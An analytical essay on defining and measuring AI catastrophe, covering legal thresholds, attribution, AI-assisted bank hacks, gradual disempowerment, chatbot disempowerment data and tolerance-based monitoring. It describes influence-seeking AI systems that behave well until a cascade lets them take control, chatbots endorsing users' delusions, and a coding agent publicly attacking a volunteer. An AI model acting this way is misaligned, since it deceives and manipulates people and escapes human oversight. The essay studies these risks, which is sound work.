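The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define existential catastrophe by what humanity would permanently lose. Bostrom defines it as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or a drastic and permanent loss of its potential. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, and the only one with an obvious place on a scale that counts deaths.

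| Threshold | People | Money | Multiple of California's 50 | Has anything other than AI done this much harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | 1 | Yes, often |
| RAISE Act, original text | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | 2 | Yes, often |
| OECD, AI disaster | No number | No number | None | Yes, often |
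| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | At least 40 | Yes, including earthquakes and epidemics |
| Forecasting tournament | About 830 million killed | No number | 17 million | Probably, in the Black Death |
| Human extinction | 8.3 billion killed | No number | 170 million | No |

From California's threshold to extinction, the number of people grows by

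$$\log_{10}\left(\frac{8.3 \times 10^9}{50}\right) \approx 8.2$$

orders of magnitude. A single airliner can exceed the lowest threshold, as the one at Ahmedabad did five times over, while the Russian turboprop crash of the same year, with 48 deaths, would have fallen just short.

There is no threshold between OpenAI's "thousands" and the tournament's 830 million, a gap that covers most of the range. OpenAI mentions "millions of deaths" when it describes the most dangerous biological capabilities, but not as a separate category of harm. If terrorists used AI to design a disease that killed 50 million people, the death toll would be a million times California's threshold but would not count as an AI catastrophe in the tournament.

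### What has and has not happened

People have already died in events that involved AI, including suicides after conversations with chatbots and crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems. There are therefore observed cases at the low end of the severity scale, but none at the high end.

No publicly known event meets the full definition in SB 53 or the original RAISE Act. There could be one the public doesn't know about, because California keeps companies' incident reports confidential. A company might be able to hide its model's part in 51 deaths, even though the deaths themselves would be hard to hide.

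News coverage in autumn 2026 still described AI catastrophe as a future event. In September, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) described researchers' warnings about engineered diseases and nuclear war. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. Tech Times UK's summary of that report, *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026), said that some insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI replied that it does not consider the scenarios in its exercises inevitable.

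One of the insiders' scenarios is a cyberattack that cuts people off from banks, the internet or essential utilities. Such an attack might be catastrophic in the executives' sense even if it killed nobody. It would then reach California's threshold only if it did more than $1 billion in property damage, and the OECD's if it strained a society's ability to cope.

The OECD's threshold is the hardest to apply. An event only has to be one that "may test" a community's capacity, so the databases probably already contain an AI disaster on a loose reading of the definition, but contain none on a strict one.

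Whether AI has ever killed more than 50 people at once also depends on what counts as AI. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 189 and 157 people, after software called MCAS responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing their noses down. The AI Incident Database lists the crashes, but most people would not call MCAS AI, because it followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. SB 53 would not cover it either, since the law applies only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

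These definitions also exclude much military activity. California's SB 53 exempts risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". When Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation criteria, they discarded a case of military AI targeting at an early step because existing rules exempt military uses. If the US armed forces lawfully used a frontier model to choose targets and the strikes killed thousands, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53.

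Dollar amounts can also be misleading. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement is related to AI and exceeds $1 billion, but it wouldn't qualify under SB 53 because the company, rather than a model, downloaded the books.

Outside war, nothing involving AI has come near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, let alone the tournament's. A model can meet OpenAI's separate "Critical" threshold without harming anybody, because that threshold concerns what the model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

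### How much of the harm must be due to AI

Big disasters nearly always have several causes, so a definition also needs a rule for how much the AI must have contributed. The OECD's rule is the loosest, since it counts any AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm. SB 53 requires a material contribution but does not define "material". It excludes information that was publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, such as a textbook.

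New York's original rule was stricter when a human did the final harm. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor", the human's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and reasonable precautions had to be capable of preventing or reducing the harm. These conditions are sensible for assigning blame but poor for counting catastrophes, because they would exclude an attack that killed 10,000 people if nobody could have foreseen or prevented it. SB 53 has a milder version of the same problem. It defines a catastrophic risk as a *foreseeable* one, which, read literally, excludes a disaster that nobody could have foreseen.

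Epidemiologists have a measure for questions like this, the *attributable fraction*:

$$A = \frac{H_1 - H_0}{H_1}$$

where $H_1$ is the harm that occurred and $H_0$ is the harm that would have occurred without the suspected cause. Suppose a poisoner kills 60 people with a model's help and would have killed 40 without it. The attributable fraction is one third. If all 60 deaths count, the attack passes California's number. If only the 20 extra deaths count, it does not. SB 53's wording seems to favour counting all 60, as long as the model's help was material, but a court could disagree.

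$H_0$ is difficult to use in practice because nobody can observe it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses a related problem by using a fixed baseline. Its test is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. A fixed year helps with measurement over time because, if each new model were compared with last year's models, each might add only a little and none would seem to make much difference.

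### The South Korean bank attacks

A series of hacks in South Korea shows how hard these rules are to apply. Around the beginning of October 2026, attackers hit at least five lenders there in about a week and exposed customers' personal information. According to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker combined ARTEX, an autonomous program for testing networks for weaknesses, with models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI and with Grok, in separate sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security firm, thinks the suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China. Police were still considering whether an individual or a group was responsible.

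*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that the banks' poor defences, as well as AI, played a part in the attack. Suppose the suspect would have breached only one of the five banks without AI, and none if all five had been well defended. The attributable fraction is then 80 per cent for AI and 100 per cent for weak security. These add up to 180 per cent because four of the breaches needed both. AI could therefore meet a rule that it must be responsible for "more than half" of a catastrophe without being the main cause.

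The use of more than one model complicates things further. If DeepSeek's model had refused to help, the suspect could perhaps have used Grok instead, and vice versa. Neither model would then have been necessary, although AI as a whole was. Testing each model separately could therefore clear every developer. New York's "substantial factor" rule handles this better, because a cause can be substantial even if another would have had the same effect. When the aim is to count catastrophes rather than to sue someone, it is better to assess all the AI involved together.

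Even if the thefts had cost more than $1 billion, they might not count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. A cyberattack by a frontier model counts only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The attack might qualify if the thief chose the targets and then left the model unattended, but it probably would not if he approved each step, even with the same banks, models and losses.

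Based on what the authorities have made public, the real attacks did not meet any of the numerical thresholds for a catastrophe. They were an AI incident, and probably a serious one if exposing so much personal information counts as a serious breach of rights.

### PHP and the November outages

The flaws that researchers found in PHP later that October are a different sort of case, because AI helped find them before criminals used them. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. According to The Next Web, researchers reported two critical flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, the only successful attacks SC Media UK reported were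 on a researcher's decoy servers.

If criminals had used the flaws to wreck thousands of websites, AI would have been involved, but it is unclear whether it would have made things better or worse. The flaws existed before the audits. Without AI, they might have gone unnoticed for another ten years, or criminals might have found them first, in which case $H_0$ would be larger than $H_1$ and the attributable fraction would be negative. As things turned out, the flaws fit the OECD's category of a hazard better than any definition of a catastrophe.

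The technology outages of 11 to 17 November look much more like a disaster, but it would be wrong to count the whole week as an AI disaster. The outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. But the Associated Press found that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

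One of the outages, at the National Security Agency, does have an indirect connection to AI. Organisations have been hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and hurried patches can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to this kind of patching. Under the OECD's "directly or indirectly" wording, somebody could argue that the outage was an AI incident because an AI system found a flaw, an engineer patched it, and the patch broke a computer. If chains that long counted, almost any computer failure could soon be classed as an AI incident, and the count would mean very little.

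No single minimum share would work well for all these cases. A shared record of individual incidents would help here too, if it listed the total harm, an estimate of how much would have occurred without the AI, and who made that estimate. Researchers who require AI to have caused most of the harm could then use the same records as those who require only a material contribution.

### When nobody is left to count

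Extinction would kill ten times as many people as the tournament's threshold of 10 per cent of humanity, but the difference is much greater for measuring safety, because extinction would leave no one to learn from it. If 10 per cent of humanity died, about 7.5 billion people would remain, and some of them would count the dead, investigate the cause and change the rules. They could also review old test results and incident reports to see which warnings had been informative. The aviation industry has learned a great deal from crashes in this way.

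Human extinction would leave no one to investigate it. Any record people can read will therefore show zero human extinctions, whether the danger was always tiny or humanity was lucky. For the same reason, nobody can improve a warning sign by checking it against an extinction.

Existential catastrophes that leave survivors are hard to identify for a different reason, which is that the survivors could not establish that the catastrophe was permanent. Ord includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia it can never escape, such as a worldwide dictatorship that uses AI to make revolt impossible. People living under that dictatorship could keep excellent records, but fifty years in, nobody would know whether it would last for ever or fall in another two hundred years. Such a regime might also come to power without killing anyone, in which case it would not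 appear on a scale of deaths.

It is arguable whether even human extinction would always count as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, which arguably includes AI systems. If machines replaced humanity and flourished, some people would call it the worst thing that ever happened, while others might say that Earth's intelligent life had only changed form. It would still be a catastrophe under the tournament's definition, because more than 10 per cent of humanity would be dead.

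## Catastrophes that build up without a single event

Toby Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction, but he expects any such catastrophe to happen at a particular moment. He uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", not for a series of smaller events that add up to something terrible. If he is right, people who measure AI safety at least know to look for a single event. A *gradual catastrophe* is a very great harm that builds up from many small changes, without a single event that marks it. It could do as much damage as a sudden catastrophe without producing an accident that anyone could count.

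### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord's remark as an example of what she calls the *decisive* view, in which an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. The usual example is a superintelligent system that pursues the wrong goal. Her alternative, the *accumulative* hypothesis, is that many less severe disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

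She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into homes through mirrors and refrigerators. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

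The attack on the power grids in Kasirzadeh's scenario has a date, so the catastrophe is less gradual than it sounds. But dating the catastrophe to the attack would be misleading, because a healthier society might have survived the same attack. Similarly, a bridge that has rusted for thirty years may collapse under an ordinary lorry, and a record that listed only the date and the lorry would be accurate but would omit the rust. An investigator who started with the blackout would have to work backwards through fifteen years of smaller harms, most of which nobody had recorded as part of a catastrophe.

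Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to critical thresholds and early signs of instability. This does not fully answer the objection, since she leaves the values of those thresholds to other work and lists the search for early warning signals among the open questions.

### Christiano's two stories

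In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a slower failure that might have no trigger. He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and keep the ones that work, but they can't learn by trial and error how to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

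Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Companies and governments put AI to work on whatever they can measure, such as profit, reported crime or reported satisfaction. At first this mostly helps, but later the measurements stop reflecting what people wanted. The police, for example, reduce complaints by hiding their failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually fixing the measures becomes too complicated for humans, who hand the job to AI systems that also pursue something easy to measure. Countries that try to stop the process fall behind economically and militarily.

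Christiano doubts there would be "any discrete point" at which most people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people really would get richer for a while, and informed observers would disagree about whether life was getting better or worse.

For measurement, this is worse than having no data, because the statistics improve instead of deteriorating as they would in an ordinary disaster. Reported crime falls, reported satisfaction rises, and one of the goals the systems pursue is to "appear to be prosperous." An analyst who trusted the official figures would conclude that society was getting safer.

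The second half of the post describes a failure with a more visible ending. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, because performing well in training helps such systems gain influence. They behave usefully until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, sets off a cascade of failures, and humans lose control. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of the cascade.

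Critics have questioned both halves. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that the first story is likely enough to worry about, though it does not claim that any of its three objections is decisive. A commenter on the original post thought Christiano's wording misled readers into imagining a takeover without robot armies. The commenter argued that any army worth having would be robotic by that stage, and that AI systems with bad goals could use it to dispossess humanity by force. If so, even a slow loss of control might end in something like Ord's decisive event.

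### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, need neither influence-seeking systems nor a triggering event. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people a fair amount of what they want.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
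3. If AI can do the work instead, the systems need people less, and people lose much of their hold over them.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company that has replaced its workers can spend the profits on lobbying for laws that help it replace more.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly to the point where they cannot feed themselves.

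Nobody has to intend the result at any step. A firm that keeps humans in charge of its purchasing loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human generals worries about a rival that doesn't. Obvious remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, everyone has enough to live on, but citizens then depend on a government that no longer needs them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil and can ignore their people.

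They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable and may even become much richer, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to obtain food, land and energy while the economy booms by the usual measures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the second outcome to a short flowchart in which AI spreads, takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to pay for basic needs.

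Even a sensible indicator could reassure people at the wrong time. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI automates the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who used wages as an early warning sign would see them rising for most of the period in which a warning might have helped.

The main criticism is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe the feedback that makes things worse but omit the feedback that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the outcome to vary by region because the European Union, China and the United States have very different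 institutions, whereas the disempowerment argument assumes a fairly uniform path to a global result.

This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth decline, but the people in these scenarios are less passive than it implies. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond by imposing more of it. She draws her accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries. Christiano expects large populist movements for reform but thinks they would be badly aimed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down, and that its machine police and soldiers would not refuse orders. Whether resistance would work therefore depends a great deal on timing, because a strike is powerful only while the employer still needs the strikers.

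### What there would be to measure

Suppose the labour share of US GDP, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 60 per cent for over a century, starts to fall by 1.5 percentage points a year as AI takes over, reaching zero after forty years. The catastrophe has no obvious onset date. It begins in year 20 if the threshold is a labour share of 30 per cent, or in year 33 if the threshold is 10 per cent. Both thresholds are round numbers that don't correspond to any event in those years.

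A gradual loss of influence also has no natural unit to count, whereas aviation can count aircraft. The whole process could count as one catastrophe, as one for each country, or as several billion, one for each person who lost influence.

The cause is also hard to isolate. Estimating the fraction of the decline attributable to AI over forty years would require guessing how those years would have gone without it. Ageing populations, trade or tax law might account for some of the decline. No single company would have caused much of it either, since each would have automated only a small part of the economy.

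The most serious gap is the lack of an agreed baseline. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular culture that humans create, and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough sign of whether people can still understand their own laws. They concede that many of these systems have no external reference point. Nobody knows how much influence ordinary people have over the economy now, or how much they ought to have. The average working week is far shorter than it was in 1870, and few people regard that as a loss of human influence. Similarly, a fall in labour's share of income could mean that people had become powerless or that they had chosen to retire early.

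### Why nobody could confirm a permanent loss

Definitions of existential catastrophe also require the loss to be permanent. Let $C(s)$ mean that people control their own future at time $s$. A permanent loss of control then means

$$\exists t \;\; \forall s > t : \; \neg C(s)$$

In words, there is some time $t$ after which people are never in control again. No finite record can confirm this, because people might still regain control later, just as the worldwide dictatorship might yet fall. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* uses this structure to argue that any procedure that must give a verdict after a finite time will misjudge some possible histories.

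A finite record cannot rule out a permanent loss either. If people lost control in 2100 and regained it in 2180, the first loss would have been temporary, but they could lose control again in 2200 and never recover. Extinction is easier to confirm. Extinct species do not come back by themselves, so an outside observer would not need a long record.

One solution is to set a limit, as aviation does when it declares an aircraft missing. A committee might treat any loss of control that lasted a hundred years as permanent. This rule would be usable but sometimes wrong, and it could not classify a loss of control as permanent until a century after it began, which would be too late to help.

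People could also argue that a loss is permanent from how it works, without waiting to see whether it lasts. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined humans delegating their work to a hundred billion AI "employees". Together these would be much more powerful than the humans, and almost none of them would want the arrangement reversed, so eventually nobody could reverse it. That argument is reasonable, but it is a forecast, so anyone who used it to check whether a warning sign predicts permanent loss would be checking one prediction against another.

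### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Smaller harms that build up are already causing trouble for people who write incident rules. When Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents, the aim was to decide which ones called for an international response. An analyst works through the following criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses?
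3. Is it so dangerous that it needs escalation before anybody confirms harm, such as stolen model weights or help with a biological weapon?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Would irreversible damage in one country affect others?
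8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness others share?

The result is a decision to escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard the case. Five of the ten incidents were escalated: an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Claude Code, sexualised images made with Grok, psychological harm from chatbots, and two related Russian influence operations. Two led to alerts. In one, researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. In the other, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code.

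The remaining three did not meet the criteria: military targeting, an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the authorities about a user who went on to carry out a school shooting. The last case failed the first criterion because the AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause.

The analysts escalated both the Grok images and the psychological harm. A single image or conversation was too minor to qualify, so they had to group the incidents in each case under the fourth criterion. Even when grouped, neither case met the severity scale's numerical descriptions for level 4 in any category of harm. Each reached level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for adding those scores. The analysts therefore seem to have escalated because they judged harm of this extent to be obviously severe. They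 were probably right, but a company with a reason to keep quiet could use the same severity scale and decide not to escalate.

Gomez and colleagues call the psychological harm a *standing condition*, meaning a continuing harm across a population, with no clear start, no end and no separate incidents. It differs from a hazard in the OECD's sense because the harm is already happening. Rules built for discrete events cannot handle it, because it is always present in many countries and so always meets the criteria about borders. An alarm triggered by those criteria would never stop, and people would learn to ignore it, but without an alarm the rules would miss one of the harms they were written to catch. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 have the same weakness, since both ask companies to report incidents.

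### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The best data on a standing condition of this kind come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

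A transcript seldom reveals somebody's real values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment *potential*, which is the chance that a conversation could have one of these effects. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions has this kind of potential too, and usually does no harm with it. The study looks for three forms:

- **Reality distortion**, for example when the AI confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them.
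- **Value judgement distortion**, when a user hands moral questions over to the AI and lets it decide whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion**, when a user lets the AI make personal decisions, such as what to write to a girlfriend, which emojis to include and how many hours to wait before sending it.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated each form as none, mild, moderate or severe in a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, after a smaller model had screened out the clearly irrelevant ones. Reality distortion potential was the form most often rated severe, in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Action distortion potential was rated severe in about 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships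 and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers also found signs that the harm had actually happened in 0.048 per cent of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018 per cent for action distortion, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and come back to say "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message do not return to say so.

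The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so many "moderate" conversations could still have been rated "severe" and vice versa. The screening step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

Gomez and colleagues cite the study as showing that severe disempowerment potential is rare but becoming more common. The trend, however, comes from different data than the rarity finding. Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so Sharma and colleagues measured the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. *Moderate or severe* potential became more common in these conversations, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Signs of actual harm rose that summer, then fell towards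 the end of the period.

Part of the rise could come from changes in who leaves ratings. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations, of which 5,000 contain an obvious mistake and 300 others show disempowerment potential. A better model then makes only 2,000 obvious mistakes, and the users who would have complained about the other 3,000 no longer leave a rating. The same 300 conversations are now 4.3 per cent of the ratings instead of 3 per cent. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility but do not attribute the rise to any one cause. They also found that the rate had risen within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain the rise.

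Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. A company that relied on complaints to find this kind of harm would therefore miss much of it, and one that trained its models on user ratings might make it worse.

The study also measures something narrower than its title suggests. Under its definition, a woman who loses her job to AI, understands why, and lives by her values is not situationally disempowered at all, even if she no longer has any influence over the economy. The rate of such disempowerment in Claude conversations could fall to zero while the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear continued.

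### How economists and epidemiologists do it

Other fields assign dates and totals to diffuse events after they happen. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when recessions begin and end. It looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and it weighs several statistics instead of applying a formula. In December 2008, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. The delay gave it time to see more data and revisions.

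Epidemiologists estimate the toll of a pandemic with *excess mortality*, the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected without the pandemic. This avoids deciding what each person died of. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, while countries had reported 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths.

Estimates of excess deaths depend on how researchers calculate the expected number of deaths. Suppose a country has 900,000, 910,000, 920,000, 930,000 and 940,000 deaths in five successive years, then a million in the next year, the first of a pandemic. If researchers use the five-year average of 920,000 as the expected number, they get 80,000 excess deaths. Continuing the upward trend instead gives an expected 950,000 and an excess of 50,000.

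Similar methods could help measure a gradual AI catastrophe. A committee could date the start of a long fall in labour's share of income, and statisticians could estimate how far the share had dropped below its earlier level. A year's delay in dating the start would not matter much if the fall took decades.

But recessions and pandemics are easier to measure than disempowerment. They end, so the committee can compare the bad period with what came before and after. They also recur, and American economists have dated more than thirty recessions since the 1850s. Everyone agrees that more deaths are worse, but people would disagree about whether less human work is worse. Measurement also depends on statisticians remaining independent and competent, which is a safe assumption in most recessions but not in Christiano's first story, where the official figures also go wrong.

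### Reacting to a change in the rate

Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring* for standing conditions. A company tracks the rate of harm and raises an alarm when it moves outside an agreed range, instead of asking whether harm has occurred. Banks treat fraud this way. They expect some every day and escalate when losses exceed a set level. AI developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and then set limits for sudden and sustained increases.

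Claude has enough traffic for this to work well on sudden changes. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations a week, a rate of 0.076 per cent gives about 1,140 cases. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly count is about $\sqrt{1140} \approx 34$. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off when the count rose by about 9 per cent.

Slow changes are harder to detect. If the rate grows by 1 per cent a week and the company compares each week with the one before, the increase is only about 11 cases, too few to trigger the alarm. Yet the rate would be 68 per cent higher after a year and about 13 times its starting level after five. Comparing every week with December 2025 instead would trigger the alarm after about nine weeks. To detect a gradual catastrophe, the baseline should stay fixed, or at least not follow the data automatically. This matters less for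 banks, because they would notice large fraud losses in their accounts.

A fixed baseline works only if the measurement method stays the same too. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that a developer can regularly publish monthly data on how people use its models. The same edition raised the sampling rate and introduced a new classifier. Changes like these are harmless in a report on usage, but a new disempowerment classifier that was 10 per cent more sensitive would trigger the alarm even if disempowerment had not increased. The company would have to run the old and new classifiers together for a while before switching.

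An alarm that reacts only to change would miss a harm that is bad but steady. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 severe conversations a day, and such an alarm would treat a constant 76,000 as normal. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, therefore want somebody to define acceptable baselines as well as the rate of change that triggers escalation.

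Who sets the tolerance matters, because a tolerance is a decision about how much harm is acceptable. Developers have the data, and Gomez and colleagues warn that without common rules, developers will set their own baselines by default. They have a reason to choose lenient ones. The Bank of England asks firms to set their own tolerances for disruption to important services, but it also supervises those firms. Something similar could work for chatbots. Each developer would propose a limit, a regulator such as the EU's AI Office would approve or tighten it, and the developer would need permission to change it later.

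It is much less clear who would set a tolerance for a whole society. A legislature could decide that the labour share should not fall below 40 per cent, or that humans must make most large investment decisions. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies will have less reason over time to keep such a limit, and could weaken it a little each year. It would be better to set the limit while governments still depend on their citizens, and to make it hard to change.

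### Would there be crises to count anyway?

Perhaps none of this is necessary, because a long decline would surely produce strikes, crashes, riots and failed systems that can be dated. Jedlička's argument lends some support to this view, since a society that fights over AI will leave plenty of evidence. Statisticians could then count these crises, much as they count aviation accidents, and use the trend to measure the decline.

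This would work only if crises became more common as the danger grew and came early enough to be useful. The scenarios differ on whether each condition holds.

| Scenario | Events that would have dates | What a count of them would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh's 2040 collapse | Cyberattacks, market crashes, wars | Much of the weakening that came first |
| Christiano's first story | Perhaps failed reform movements | Nearly everything |
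| Christiano's second story | Occasional serious AI failures, then a cascade | Systems that behave well until the cascade |
| Relative disempowerment | Strikes and protests, mostly early on | The loss of influence after protest stops working |
| Absolute disempowerment | Deaths from hunger and other deprivation | The earlier stages, when people could still act |

The objection is strongest for Kasirzadeh's scenario. The smaller disruptions in it include data breaches and attacks on infrastructure, which companies and governments already record. A steady increase in serious incidents would be a reasonable warning, even if nobody could tell which one would trigger the catastrophe.

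Counting events works least well for relative disempowerment, where the count could move in the wrong direction. People strike when they have something to withhold. As employers come to need them less, strikes might first multiply and then disappear, so that the years with the fewest strikes would be those in which people had the least power. Textile machinery kept spreading after the Luddites' brief campaign, so anyone who measured the threat to weavers by attacks on machines would have wrongly concluded that it was nearly over.

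Counting crises also brings back the problem of identifying their cause. Christiano admits that the immediate effects of the cascade he describes might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary war or the breakdown of any other complicated system. A hundred riots over food prices could result from AI systems outbidding people for land and energy, or from a bad harvest.

Absolute disempowerment would eventually show up in death registers, even if people disagreed about its cause. Excess mortality would reveal a famine even in a country with a booming economy, as long as someone was still recording deaths.

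## What the absence of a catastrophe says about its probability

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. In the four years since, no publicly known event outside war has met any of the numerical definitions of an AI catastrophe. That rules out the very highest estimates of the danger, but little else. If AI had a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of four years without one would be one in 10,000.

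### The rule of three

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability $p$ every year, and the years are independent, so that one year's result has no bearing on the next. The chance of $n$ clean years in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that still fits the record reasonably well, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

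If the true risk per trial were above the 95% upper bound, there would be less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no catastrophes in $n$ independent trials. For large $n$, this bound is close to $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or about $3/n$, since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the *rule of three* well known in a 1983 medical paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero. By this rule, a surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death can say only that the risk of death is probably below 3 per cent.

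| Clean years | 95% upper bound on the yearly risk | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Does not work |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Four years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of anything from zero to about 53 per cent. Getting the upper bound below 1 per cent would take 299 such years. The calculation also does not account for the severity of the catastrophe. It gives the same 53 per cent bound for an AI disaster that kills at least 51 people and for one that kills everybody, although the second must be less likely because it is only one of the ways the first could happen.

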